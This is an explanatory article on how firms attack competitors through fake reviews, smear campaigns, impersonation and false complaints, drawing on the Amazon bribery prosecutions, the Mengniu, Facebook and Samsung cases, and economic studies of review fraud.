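# Fake reviews, smears and impersonation used by firms against competitors

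## How and why one firm attacks another under a false identity

Some firms damage competitors while posing as someone else. They pose as customers, complain in the name of law firms that do not exist, or publish in the competitor's own name. The best-known tool is the fake review, which describes an experience its writer never had, whether it praises or attacks. The person or firm that pays for an attack is its sponsor, and the people who carry it out may not have heard of the victim until they received the order.

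One example comes from Amazon's Marketplace, where outside merchants sell alongside Amazon. From at least 2017, a group of consultants to those merchants bribed Amazon employees and contractors for favours, some of which hurt other sellers. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020) alleged that insiders passed on details of Amazon's algorithms, which let the consultants flood competitors' pages with invented negative reviews. In September 2023 a federal judge in Seattle sentenced one consultant, Joseph Nilsen, to 18 months in prison after he pleaded guilty. According to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023), he and his partner Kristen Leccese both manipulated customer reviews of competing products.

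The guilty pleas establish that the attacks happened and who carried them out, but much less about the merchants who hired and paid the consultants. All six defendants had worked as consultants (at least three also ran their own shops), and the prosecutors did not name the paying clients in their announcements.

### The forms an attack takes

The simplest form of attack is the false negative review. Someone gives the product one star and describes a fault it may not have. Several such reviews lower the average rating. A single review can do more harm if it claims the product is dangerous, because Amazon may suspend a product while it checks a safety complaint. According to the technology site Gizmodo, prosecutors in the Seattle case alleged that $5,000 bought a "takedown", in which an insider would buy a competitor's product and leave a negative review that triggered its suspension.

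A firm can also attack a competitor by buying it fake praise. Amazon punishes sellers who buy good reviews for themselves, so the clumsier the fakes look, the better they serve the attacker. Sellers call this a five-star bomb. An article that Longreads excerpted traces the tactic to Amazon's crackdown on fake five-star reviews, which gave merchants a new way to get each other suspended. The Seattle indictment contained an allegation of this kind, according to a summary on the seller blog EcomCrew, *Six Amazon Sellers, Consultants, Lawyers, and Employees Have Charges Filed Against Them*. The tactic is especially hard on the victim, who has to persuade the platform that somebody else paid for the reviews.

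Smear content consists of articles, posts, images and videos that make false, damaging claims about a firm or its products. It can appear on a forum or video site rather than on a review page or where the product is sold, and its publisher need not pretend to have bought anything.

Impersonation means posing as another person or firm, real or invented. Every made-up customer is therefore an impersonation, but posing as the competitor itself is more valuable to an attacker. The Seattle defendants came close to this when they tampered with competitors' product pages. The indictment, *United States v. Rosenberg, et al* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020), reproduces altered pages for diet pills and other products. Prosecutors said the attackers meant the replacement images to drive buyers away and intimidate the sellers. A shopper who landed on such a page would naturally blame the merchant. Attackers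 can also pose as a competitor's staff, and can now do so with deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

In the last form, an attacker files a false complaint, either in another's name or based on rights nobody holds. One case is proved. Hadis Nuhanovic, a seller and consultant in the Seattle scheme, pleaded guilty, and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* describes how he and others got a competitor suspended with a false intellectual-property complaint. Prosecutors did not specify there whether the victim competed with Nuhanovic's own shop or a client's. According to EcomCrew's account of the indictment, a client offered Nilsen $35,000 to wipe out a competitor's account, and the conspirators registered a web address for an invented law firm and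 complained in its name to Amazon, which promptly suspended the competitor.

Amazon has since gone to court over complaints like these. In September 2024, it announced a lawsuit accusing a group of obtaining invalid trademarks, using them to enter its programme for brand owners, and sending false infringement notices to get other sellers removed (Amazon, 2024). A year later it sued a California lawyer and several Chinese companies over thousands of allegedly fraudulent trademark registrations and takedown notices. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Accuses Attorney, Chinese Trademark Companies of Fraud* (2025), the complaint alleges that the lawyer let the companies use her signature. Both suits target those who allegedly filed or enabled the notices, so they don't by themselves show whether rival merchants paid for any of them.

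### Who may be behind it

A merchant who finds twenty new one-star reviews in the morning will usually suspect a competitor. That is one possibility among several.

The competitor may have written the fake reviews itself or had employees do it, but perhaps more often it hires someone. A review broker sells fake reviews or recruits people to post them. In China, paid posters who work in bulk through many accounts are called a water army. The Seattle consultants offered a broader service. According to the IRS (2022), one of them, Rohit Kadimisetty, acted as a go-between, assigning tasks on behalf of merchants and arranging the bribes for insiders in India, and the services included attacks on competing sellers. Ephraim Rosenberg, the best known of the six, admitted his part in the bribery, but the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023)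 notes that there is no evidence he attacked other merchants.

Some attackers have no interest in the victim's market. Traffic farmers earn advertising or creator payments from platforms by publishing whatever draws views, such as a scandal about a well-known product. Their posts can greatly help the victim's competitors, even when the farmers have no connection to them.

An extortionist wants money from the victim. EcomCrew recounts an allegation close to extortion: a merchant would not pay a consultant's bill, so the consultant asked Nilsen to deface the merchant's listings "to send a message", and Nilsen restored the page once the merchant paid. To an outsider, this would have looked like a typical attack by a competitor.

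Negative reviews can also come from real customers who are angry, including some who were recruited to write fake praise. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) reports interviews with people who buy products and review them for a promised refund. They said they leave a negative review if the refund never arrives. In some cases, an agent between the seller and the reviewer had kept the money. A seller that thought it had paid these reviewers would be wrong to blame a competitor for their negative reviews.

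The victim can rarely work out what happened, because it sees so little of the evidence. A merchant sees a star rating, some text and an account name. Amazon does not give merchants contact details for the customers who review their products, as the U.S. Attorney's Office noted in the indictment, so a merchant cannot ask a reviewer what went wrong. Amazon also keeps a running log on each seller account, which may contain confidential complaints from other merchants, and does not show it to the seller. Prosecutors alleged that the conspirators concealed their identities with aliases, intermediaries and payment accounts in other people's names.

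A "verified" label means that the platform has linked a review to a confirmed purchase or experience. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) treats verified reviews as more likely to come from genuine customers, which is reasonable on average. But the label offers limited protection because an attacker can buy the product, and the alleged $5,000 takedown started with a purchase.

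PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a British merchant's complaint that shows the limits of what a victim can establish alone. Buyers using a few accounts ordered from him over two weeks, asked for refunds and left one-star feedback, then claimed that his goods were counterfeit. He blames a competitor whose prices he could beat. His best evidence is that the buyers placed many orders to different addresses, which he takes to mean that the competitor was passing the goods on to its own customers. He may be right, but a careless reseller with unhappy customers could leave much the same trail, and nothing in the orders identifies who ran the accounts.

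The Seattle case came out differently because investigators could obtain emails and trace payments. It still took years. Gizmodo quotes Amazon as saying it reported suspicious behaviour to the FBI in 2018, and the last two American defendants were sentenced five years later. Researchers who study large numbers of reviews, by contrast, can see patterns across a whole site but not who paid. Lerman and colleagues, for example, suggest that firms are using AI-written reviews against rivals, but they offer this as a plausible interpretation of a shift in ratings.

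### When an attack pays

Leaving spite aside for the moment, a firm that considers an attack is considering a purchase. It pays if

**d × L × m > n × c + p × F**

The left side is the attacker's gain, where L is the number of sales the victim loses over the life of the attack, d is the share of those sales that moves to the attacker, and m is the attacker's profit on each sale. The right side is the attacker's cost, which is n posts at c each, plus the chance p of getting caught times the penalty F. A language model, an AI system that writes text on request, such as the models behind ChatGPT, mainly affects c, the price of each post.

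The chance p depends on two steps. Somebody has to notice that the posts are false, and then somebody has to connect them to the sponsor. To use invented figures, if a platform spots half of all attacks and someone traces only one in fifty of those to a payer, p is 1 percent. For a sponsor who works through a broker, the second step matters more.

F includes any action taken by the platform, such as closing the attacker's account, or by a court. Besides criminal charges, three kinds of legal claim come up repeatedly. Unfair competition law lets a firm or the state act against dishonest conduct in trade. Commercial defamation, which some legal systems call trade libel or disparagement, covers false statements of fact that damage a firm's reputation or goods. The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness, and is relevant when an attacker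 uses a real person's face.

In this invented example, an attacker buys 20 fake negative reviews at $10 each, and the victim loses 200 sales. Each sale is worth $10 in profit to the seller who makes it instead. Assume that every lost buyer still buys from someone in the same market, and that the remaining sellers share those buyers equally.

| | Two sellers in the market | Ten sellers in the market |
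|---|---|---|
| Share of lost sales that reaches the attacker (d) | 1 | 1/9 |
| Extra sales for the attacker | 200 | about 22 |
| Extra profit | $2,000 | about $222 |
| Cost of the reviews | $200 | $200 |
| Left over, before any penalty | $1,800 | about $22 |

Attacks are harder to deter in markets with fewer sellers. If the chance of getting caught is 1 percent, the penalty has to reach $180,000 to make an attack unprofitable in a market with two sellers, but only about $2,200 in a market with ten. If the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the penalty, or p × F) is $100, an attack is profitable with seven sellers but loses money with eight.

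The victim suffers the same harm in both columns, but the gains are distributed differently. In the market of ten, the eight sellers who did nothing pick up about 178 of the 200 lost sales and roughly $1,778 in profit, if their margins match the attacker's, and they run no risk. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) makes the general argument about lobbying that hurting one rival also benefits all the others, so sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. Unlike lobbyists, shops do not compete for a fixed prize, which if anything further weakens the case for attacking, since some shoppers who are put off will buy nothing. If half of those shoppers buy nothing, the attacker's gain in the ten-seller market falls to about $111, less than the reviews cost.

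A firm that praises itself keeps all of the gain. Suppose the same $200 buys 20 fake five-star reviews of the firm's own product, and they bring in 100 extra sales, half as many as the attack destroys. Those sales are worth $1,000. If the firm has only one competitor, the attack is worth more, at $2,000. With three sellers in the market the two are worth the same, and with four or more the fake praise is worth more. The exact crossing point depends on the made-up figure of 100 sales and on the assumption that both carry the same risk. But the pattern holds fairly generally, and a dishonest firm in a crowded market often does better by praising itself.

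Several things can reverse this. The most obvious is a market with few sellers, which can exist even on a huge platform if the product is specialised enough. Nilsen described a request of this kind to the court. According to EcommerceBytes' *Mysterious 'Mr K' Behind Two Defendants in the Amazon Bribery Case?* (2023), he said that in November 2019 a client asked him to attack its leading competitor, a small seller of hemp oil, so that the client could take more of the market. Nilsen said he refused and warned the target. He was asking a judge for leniency at the time, and EcommerceBytes removed the names because it had not confirmed his story, so the client's role is only an allegation.

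A seller's gain from an attack depends as much on its rank as on the number of sellers. Many shoppers buy from whichever seller comes next on the page, so the victim's lost buyers do not split evenly among the others, as the table assumes for simplicity. If half of them move to the seller ranked just below, that seller's d is one half even in a market of ten, and it gains $1,000. Amazon's "buy box", which offers shoppers a default seller on a product page, strengthens this effect because the seller next in line for the default position may get most of the sales.

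A firm may also have little left to gain from praising its own product. A product that averages 4.9 stars cannot rise much, but the product ranked above it can still fall. Attacking a competitor may also be less risky. Lerman and colleagues suggest that platforms may be less likely to detect a negative review of another firm than a firm's attempt to inflate its own rating, because they look hard for inflated ratings. This makes sense, since any of the victim's competitors could have written a fake one-star review, while a fake five-star review has an obvious beneficiary.

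Finally, an attack may remove the victim altogether, which makes L very large. The Seattle indictment lists a takedown priced at $5,000. At the hypothetical $10 of profit per sale, the attacker would need 500 diverted sales to cover that price, before any penalty. A client allegedly offered $35,000 for the destruction of a competitor's account, which would take 3,500 diverted sales to recover. In a market of ten equal sellers, where the attacker gains one ninth of the sales the victim loses, the victim would have to lose 31,500. The client presumably expected a much larger share than that, or was no longer weighing the price against the likely profit.

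Some attackers want more than commercial gain. In the indictment, the U.S. Attorney's Office gave two motives for the attacks, competitive advantage and the wish "to settle other scores", and a calculation of gains and losses does not account for the second. Evidence from crowdsourcing contests suggests that gain is still a real motive. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) examines contests in which participants can rate each other's entries, and some give competitors zero stars. The study found that old grudges between particular pairs of people could not explain the pattern, and that sabotage occurred in addition to such rivalries. But a contestant risks almost nothing by giving a zero-star rating, so the study supports gain as a motive without showing whether an attack is worthwhile for a firm.

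*Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a study in which restaurants facing more competition were more likely to receive fake negative reviews. This appears to conflict with the crowded-market argument, but it may not contradict the formula. A restaurant with more competitors may have a close substitute nearby, which raises d. The formula also describes only one attacker's decision, and a victim with nine competitors has nine potential attackers. Each has a weaker reason to attack than a sole competitor would, but only one needs to act, and the victim will find it harder to identify the attacker among more competitors.

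## Hired posters and the first measurements, 2010 to 2016

In July 2010, posts on Chinese forums warned that a brand of milk from Yili, one of the country's leading dairy firms, contained deep-sea fish oil, which many people believed could cause early puberty in children. The writers claimed to be pregnant women and parents, but a public relations agency had organised the posts for a manager at Mengniu, Yili's biggest competitor. This is one of three early cases in which the sponsor became known, along with those involving Facebook in 2011 and Samsung in 2013.

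### Three campaigns with a known sponsor

Prosecutors said the idea came from An Yong, a brand manager in Mengniu's liquid milk division, according to the South China Morning Post's *Mengniu smear blitz against Yili ends with jail sentences*. A deputy general manager at the agency, BossePR, had two of her staff carry it out. Hired writers posted on almost 100 forums, popular bloggers criticised Yili's products, and the story reached more than 5,000 instant-messaging groups. The court counted 491 fabricated press releases and posts, which drew more than 2.6 million clicks, according to *6 sentenced for plot to defame business rival* on the Shanghai news site Shine. The Associated Press, in *China's dairy producers abuse tainted milk scandal*, puts the cost at 280,000 yuan, then about $41,000. That is about $84 per item, or less than two cents per click.

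The attack was well timed, because milk contaminated with melamine had killed six children two years earlier and parents were ready to believe that a milk product was unsafe. The market also suited the attack. Mengniu and Yili were both market leaders, so there was a good chance that a parent who stopped buying one brand would switch to the other.

According to a Yili statement in Shine's *Dairy executive under arrest in probe into false online claims*, the company noticed the posts in July and called the police, who traced them to Mengniu and the agency. The public learned of the inquiry only in October, when what looked like an internal Yili document about it leaked onto microblogs. Chen (2010) reported in *Dairy giant Mengniu in smear scandal* that on 20 October Mengniu denied plotting attacks with a public relations company. Mengniu apologised two days later.

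Six people, including An and his assistant, pleaded guilty. The court gave An a suspended sentence of ten months and the agency's deputy manager a suspended sentence of a year. The other four went to jail for between three and six months. Mengniu's own involvement has not been proved. The company dismissed An and said he had acted without permission, hoping to raise his sales bonus by driving customers away from Yili, where he used to work. Police said at the time of the arrests that there was no "deeper background". There is some evidence to the contrary, though it does not show that any executive knew. BossePR was Mengniu's long-standing agency, and *Milk giant's word of mouth campaign turns foul* (Jin, 2010) reported that its founder carried business cards that called him assistant to Mengniu's president. The campaign also cost about 14 times the average Chinese annual income, which is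 a lot for one manager to spend in pursuit of a bonus.

In its leaked document, Yili accused Mengniu of a second attack, on the formula maker Synutra. That summer, parents said that infant formula had caused baby girls to develop breasts. China's health ministry tested the formula and cleared it in mid-August, but Synutra's shares had already lost a third of their value, according to Time. Mengniu denied any part in the scare, and the reported convictions concern only the attack on Yili, so Mengniu's role in the Synutra case is an allegation. The affair made the Chinese press look much harder at paid "online pushers", according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. The mass-produced smears of 2025 and 2026 come from the same kind of business.

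Facebook hired the public relations agency Burson-Marsteller to persuade journalists and bloggers to criticise Social Circle, a Google service that collected data about people's online connections. The agency approached them openly but kept its client's name secret. One of its staff told the blogger Christopher Soghoian that Google had designed the service to "build deeply personal dossiers on millions of users", in breach of an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Soghoian thought the agency was exaggerating the problem, according to Silicon UK's *Facebook Attempted To Smear Google Over Privacy*, and he published the emails. USA Today looked into a similar pitch and found it largely untrue, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Facebook Caught Hiring PR Firm To Smear And Attack Google* (2011).

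The emails showed who was spreading the criticism but not who was paying for it. The client was Facebook, although most people had guessed Microsoft and some had guessed Apple, since both had an obvious motive. Facebook admitted its role after Dan Lyons of the Daily Beast confronted it with evidence. Lyons would not reveal how he had identified the client, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook-Google rivalry intensifies with PR fiasco (Update)* (2011).

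Facebook admitted only that it should have disclosed its role in the campaign, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Smear campaign has Facebook's face red* (2011) reported. It said it had never authorised or intended a smear and had wanted to prompt investigations into Google's use of data. Burson-Marsteller also apologised, but argued that the campaign was not a serious matter.

Samsung's campaign in Taiwan lasted much longer. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission found that from 2007 to 2012 a marketing firm, OpenTide Taiwan, hired people to write about Samsung phones on the forum Mobile 1 without disclosing that they were paid. The hired writers answered criticism, introduced new models and compared them with other brands, according to the Taipei Times (2013), and the commission traced about 200 accounts. Samsung employees also posted without saying who they worked for. Both groups stressed supposed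 flaws in the flagship phone of the local competitor HTC, according to Dawn's *Samsung fined in Taiwan for hiring critics to attack rival* (2013).

The commission opened its inquiry in April 2013, after a website published what it said were internal documents about the campaign. Samsung Taiwan apologised on Facebook for "any inconvenience and confusion" and stopped the posts. That October the commission fined Samsung NT$10 million (about $340,000) out of a possible NT$25 million, according to Marketing Week's *Samsung fined for posting fake HTC reviews* (2013). It also fined OpenTide NT$3 million, according to AppleInsider's *Samsung fined for slanderous marketing by Taiwanese regulators*, and a subcontractor NT$50,000. Earlier that year it had fined Samsung NT$300,000 for misleading advertising about a phone's camera, according to *Taiwan body fines Samsung for blasting local rival (Update)*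 (2013).

It is less clear how much of what the posters wrote was false. Elmer-DeWitt (2013) wrote in *Samsung fined $340,000 for astroturfing in Taiwan* that Samsung's subsidiary had admitted hiring students to post fake benchmark reviews and to report, falsely, that HTC's phones were "constantly crashing". The commission didn't need to prove that the posts were false, because it relied on Article 24 of Taiwan's Fair Trade Act, which prohibits deceptive or obviously unfair conduct that can affect trade. It had never before punished companies for such conduct. Taiwan's Central News Agency, on its site Focus Taiwan, described the offence as giving a misleading impression of what consumers thought of Samsung and its competitors. On that reading, even an accurate paid post about an HTC phone could break the law.

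Evidence from outside the posts revealed the sponsor in each of these cases. Yili's staff could see that someone was attacking their milk, but the police had to find out who. Soghoian knew about the Google campaign because the agency had written to him, and internal documents exposed Samsung's role. Such cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is, because campaigns whose participants all keep quiet are never counted.

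### Hotels with a competitor next door

Economists wanted to measure fake reviews without having to identify who wrote them. One option was to look for telltale language. In 2011, Ott and colleagues paid people to write fake hotel reviews and trained an algorithm to tell them from real ones. The fakes contained less detail about the hotel's layout, for example. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier objected in *Promotional Reviews* (2014) that the hired writers had never visited the hotels, while a hotel employee writing a fake review would know the layout. They used a different method, which did not require them to decide whether any particular review was fake.

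They compared two travel sites, TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, which made each fake more expensive and tied it to a credit card. If hotels write fake reviews, more of them should appear on TripAdvisor.

TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general. At the average hotel, 25 percent of TripAdvisor reviews gave one or two stars, against 15 percent on Expedia. Because this gap may reflect differences between the sites' users, Mayzlin and colleagues tested whether it was wider for hotels that somebody had a reason to attack. To take invented figures, suppose the gap is 12 percentage points for a hotel with a competitor next door and 10 for a similar hotel on its own. The general harshness of TripAdvisor's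 users affects both hotels equally, so the 2-point difference would be the estimate of the neighbour's effect.

Their theory also predicts that neighbouring hotels whose owners have few properties should post the most fake reviews. A fake review affects one hotel, but the punishment for it can hit every hotel under the same owner. When an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited good reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and also removed reviews from others in its group. Archon Hospitality, which owned 41 hotels in the sample, therefore had far more to lose from being caught than the owner of a single hotel.

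The paper's appendix puts this into a small model of two competing firms. Each chooses an amount of effort, e, to spend on negative reviews of the other. An extra unit of effort wins the attacker 1/(2t) of the market, where t measures how strongly customers are attached to one firm or the other for reasons other than price and quality. At a price P, the extra unit therefore brings in P/(2t). The expected harm from exposure is (γ/2)e², where γ reflects how badly exposure would hurt the firm, so the extra unit costs γe. The firm stops where the gain equals the cost:

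**e = P / (2γt)**

Attacks increase when the two firms are close substitutes (a small t) and when the attacker has little to lose (a small γ). Customers in this model know that firms post fakes and discount them perfectly, so nobody chooses the wrong hotel. Firms post them anyway, because customers who expect fakes would underrate a firm that posted none.

For the data, Mayzlin and colleagues collected all the reviews of 2,931 hotels that appeared on both sites in October 2011, about 350,000 from TripAdvisor and 124,000 from Expedia. The hotels were in mid-sized American cities, ranked roughly 25th to 75th by population, where it is fairly easy to tell which hotels compete. They counted any hotel within 500 metres as a neighbour. In the simplest comparison, having a neighbour widened the gap in one- and two-star reviews by 1.9 percentage points. A fuller version separated the neighbours by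 type, and adding up its estimates gives the following:

| The hotel's only neighbour | Wider gap in one- and two-star reviews than at a hotel with no neighbour |
|---|---|
| Independent hotel, small owner | 4.7 points |
| Chain hotel, small owner | 3.0 points |
| Chain hotel, owner with several hotels | 0.4 points |

The pattern fits the theory closely. An independent neighbour with a small owner makes the most difference, and a neighbour with a large owner makes hardly any. For a hotel with the average 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 4.7 points is about six negative reviews on top of the 30 or so it would have anyway. The statistical evidence for a difference between large and small owners is strong. The evidence for an extra effect from an independent neighbour is weaker, significant only at the 10 percent level.

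Hotels also seem to have posted positive reviews of themselves. In the same kind of comparison with Expedia, an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner would have.

These results assume that TripAdvisor's and Expedia's users do not differ in how they feel about a hotel's ownership or its neighbours. That is easy to doubt for the five-star result, since TripAdvisor's users may simply like independent hotels more. It is much harder to doubt for the negative reviews, because most guests don't know who owns the hotel they are staying in, let alone the one next door. For the assumption to fail there, TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike a Fairfield Inn more than Expedia's do because the owner of the Days Inn next door has only one hotel.

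Mayzlin and colleagues tested the assumption by removing their controls for the hotels' age, class, location and other features. If hidden differences between hotels were producing the results, controlling for the visible ones should shrink the estimates. Adding the controls cut the five-star estimates by about half, but it raised the basic neighbour effect from 1.2 to 1.9 points and only slightly reduced the large-owner effect on negative reviews. They repeated the analysis with a third site, Orbitz, and got similar but sometimes smaller results. The evidence for attacks on neighbours is therefore better than the evidence for self-praise, which is unusual in this field.

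A check on one-time reviewers gave the findings less support. Nearly a quarter of the TripAdvisor reviews came from accounts that had posted only once, the easiest kind to invent, and these reviews were more extreme than the rest. If they were mostly fake, the neighbour effects should have been especially strong among them. Instead, the effects were mostly too weak to tell from chance, and having a neighbour did not raise the share of one-time reviewers. Mayzlin and colleagues suggest that TripAdvisor may already have deleted the most suspicious negative reviews, and that competent fakers avoid such accounts. Both explanations are plausible, but it may simply be that many people who review once are real guests who had a very good or very bad stay.

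Whatever checks are added, the design can measure only how much more faking goes on around some hotels than others, not the total. It cannot distinguish the six extra reviews from the other thirty, or show that a particular neighbour paid for them. But comparing places where faking is easy with places where it is hard proved useful, and Lerman, Rigbi and Dover applied the idea in 2026 to verified and unverified reviews.

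### The reviews Yelp filtered out

The review site Yelp uses an algorithm to filter out reviews it classes as suspicious. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated the filtered reviews as a stand-in for fakes. Yelp had filtered about 16 percent of the restaurant reviews they studied, and the problem was growing. Restaurants were more likely to commit review fraud when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to do it. The study is also the source of the earlier finding that restaurants with more competition are more likely to receive fake negative reviews, where "fake" means filtered out by Yelp's algorithm.

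Filtering a review does not prove that it is fake. The algorithm can reject an honest diner who posts one furious review and never posts again, and it can miss a careful forgery. These errors matter more for some findings than for others. For example, Luca and Zervas report that filtered reviews are more extreme than others, but an algorithm that treats extreme ratings as a warning sign would produce that result even if every review were honest.

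The algorithm's mistakes are less likely to explain the finding about competition. If the algorithm made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, those mistakes would not increase when a competitor opened nearby. They could produce this result only if competition brought in more honest negative reviews of the kind the algorithm rejects. That could happen if, for example, a new restaurant drew diners from outside the area who tried the older place once, liked it less and said so from a new account. A simpler explanation is that competitors had a motive to post fake negative reviews, and this agrees with what Mayzlin and colleagues found by a method that used no filter.

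A Yelp vice president welcomed the study, writing on the company's blog that it "confirms something we have long known" about businesses with poor reputations, according to Boston University. This is weak support, because Yelp has a commercial interest in people trusting its filter. Economists have remained careful. Nguyen, writing in 2026, still calls the filtered reviews a proxy for fraud and describes the hotel results as "patterns consistent with" fake reviewing.

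Luca and Zervas answered the objection better with a second set of data, on businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting. These data identified the buyers without relying on the algorithm, and they supported the main results. But a business that solicits fake reviews may well want praise for itself, so the sting is better evidence of which firms cheat than of whom they attack. The case that local competitors were behind the negative reviews still rests on motive and timing, and motive alone had wrongly pointed to Microsoft when the client was Facebook.

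## The trade in fake reviews and false complaints since 2015

By 2020, Amazon sellers were advertising for fake reviews in Facebook groups, so economists could observe the trade directly instead of inferring it from differences between two websites. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) had research assistants join these groups and record which products the sellers were promoting. They found about 1,500 over nine months.

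The groups were private but easy to find. Between late March and October 2020, the researchers counted about 23 on an average day. The average group had 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. Together, the groups had roughly 13,000 requests a day, though this overstates the trade somewhat because some sellers posted in several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but they soon reappeared. According to Letting Agent Today's *Fake Reviews* (2023), the British consumer organisation Which? found 14 groups in 2023 that traded reviews for Amazon, Google and Trustpilot, with more than 62,000 members in total.

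### How a seller buys a five-star review

Sellers often use agents to recruit reviewers. Oak and Shafiq (2021) joined a Facebook group with 900,000 members and surveyed 38 agents and 36 reviewers for *The Fault in the Stars*, a study of underground review services. Unpaid reviewers described taking revenge. Eight agents shared spreadsheets listing about 1,600 products that needed five-star reviews. Some files also contained training slides for agents and leader boards showing each agent's reviews and bonus.

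The agent finds a willing shopper and points her to the product. She buys it on Amazon at full price and sends the agent a screenshot of the order. The screenshot includes the order number, which lets the seller check whether she returns the product. When it arrives, she posts a five-star review. Once Amazon has published the review, she sends a screenshot of that too. The seller then refunds her outside Amazon, usually through PayPal, and pays the agent a commission. She can keep the product or resell it.

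These reviewers are ordinary Amazon customers who occasionally write a fake review in exchange for a free product, and most of their other purchases may be genuine. Some presumably try what they review, but He and colleagues note that many haven't used the product or even opened the box. They also have to give five stars to be paid, whereas Amazon's own programme, Vine, gives reviewers free products and lets them criticise what they receive.

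About 15 percent of the products that He and colleagues found came with a fee on top of the refund. The fee averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15, so most of the seller's cost is the product itself. In a hypothetical case, a product sells for $25, Amazon keeps $4, and the seller spends $8 making and shipping it. The seller receives $21, refunds $25 and loses the $8 spent on the product, so the review costs $12 before any commission.

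The refund system suits praise better than attacks, because a verified negative review of a competitor costs the sponsor more. If the competitor's product also sells for $25, the sponsor has to refund the reviewer the full $25 and gets none of it back from the sale, while the competitor earns its usual $13. The sponsor can avoid this by settling for an unverified review or by having the reviewer return the product.

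Buying five-star reviews also leaves better evidence of who paid, because the request names a product whose seller has an obvious reason to want them. A request for one-star reviews would name only the victim. A competitor could in principle request five-star reviews to get the product suspended, but few would want to refund dozens of a rival's customers.

### What the praise achieved

In the weeks after sellers bought fake reviews, their products received roughly twice as many reviews per week. Average ratings also rose, but fell back to their old level within two to four weeks. The products' search positions and sales ranks (Amazon's ordering of products by sales) stayed better for more than four weeks. When the campaigns ended, sales fell significantly. New products gained more at first, then declined in much the same way.

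This doesn't prove that the reviews caused the extra sales, because a seller who buys reviews may also cut prices or advertise more. To address this, He and colleagues studied a short period in which Amazon deleted many reviews at once. Sellers who had bought fake reviews just before the purge didn't get the usual boost from them, although they otherwise behaved like sellers who bought at other times. Products that kept their reviews did significantly better in the sales ranking. Sellers could hardly have predicted the purge, so this is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

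Products from sellers who bought fake reviews had a slightly higher average rating than comparable products, and many already had a large number of reviews. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands.

Some economists have argued that fake praise may do little harm. If good products gain the most from a higher rating, their sellers will buy the most reviews, and the reviews will work much like advertising. New products could also use them to get started. Sherry He and colleagues tested this by following products' ratings after sellers stopped buying reviews. If the products were good, real customers should have kept praising them. Instead, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, even for new products, and those reviews focused on the products' quality.

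The complaints about quality suggest that disappointed customers wrote most of the one-star reviews. Some may have come from competitors, or from reviewers who never got their refunds. A seller that had a good rating a few weeks earlier could easily think that a competitor had attacked.

Fake praise can hurt a competitor without mentioning it, since a product that moves up the search results pushes others down. That harm is hard to reverse. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews on the products in the study, but took more than 100 days on average, long after the boost to ratings had gone. Oak and Shafiq found that Amazon had removed only 0.1 percent of the 1,600 products on their agents' lists.

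Reviewers in the refund trade have bought the product, so their reviews count as verified. As He and colleagues point out, this also means that the method Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier used on hotels, comparing verified with unverified reviews, would not expose these fakes.

### What the brokers' websites sold

Facebook groups connect sellers with individual shoppers. Other brokers run websites where customers can order reviews in bulk, often from accounts the broker controls. Much of what outsiders know about these websites comes from lawsuits, most of them filed by Amazon. Amazon (2024) says it first sued review brokers in 2015. That year it went to court to stop 1,000 suppliers of false reviews, according to the Consumers Council of Canada (2020). In 2023 alone, Amazon took legal action against more than 150 people and companies in the United States, China and Europe.

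Amazon's lawsuits are a biased sample, because Amazon chooses whom to sue and describes the defendants in its own words. They are better evidence of what a broker offered, which was usually posted on a public website, than of what it delivered or to whom.

Most of the services promoted the businesses that paid for them. Amazon accused Dragon-Dealz and Reviewerschannel of helping sellers offer refunds for positive reviews, and said that Reviewerschannel sought reviewers in 11 countries. The operators of AMZ Mastery allegedly sold votes that marked fake reviews as "helpful", which moves a review up the product page. Auction Sentinel sold five-star feedback on the sellers themselves. A court in 2024 ordered its operators to give up their profits, and Amazon took over the website. In 2025, Amazon and Tripadvisor sued the operators of an Italian site in a Milan court, alleging that they offered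 refunds and other incentives for five-star reviews.

Brokers serve local businesses too. In September 2026 Singapore's competition regulator alleged that one provider had supplied about 100 businesses with AI-written reviews and with paid reviewers recruited on the messaging app Telegram. He also gave the businesses a dashboard for managing their ratings, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026).

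Three of the lawsuits also describe attacks for sale. In October 2024 Google and Amazon filed parallel suits against the people behind Bigboostup. Google alleged that they had published more than 1,000 fake reviews on Google Maps and offered positive or negative reviews of almost any business in the world, according to Tech.co's *Amazon and Google Go After Fake Reviews Site in Court*. The man named as the site's owner denied wrongdoing and said he had "not sold any product".

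The largest case concerned a network of websites that sold five-star reviews and fraudulent seller accounts. In 2025 a judge in King County, Washington, transferred more than 75 of the network's domains to Amazon. The operators had also offered to post fake negative reviews on competitors' products, according to Amazon's lawyers, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

In July 2025 Amazon and the Better Business Bureau, a North American organisation that publishes profiles and reviews of businesses, sued the operators of the website Skitsolutionbd. The site's services included fake negative reviews aimed at competitors, according to Amazon's *Second joint lawsuit with Better Business Bureau targets fake review brokers*.

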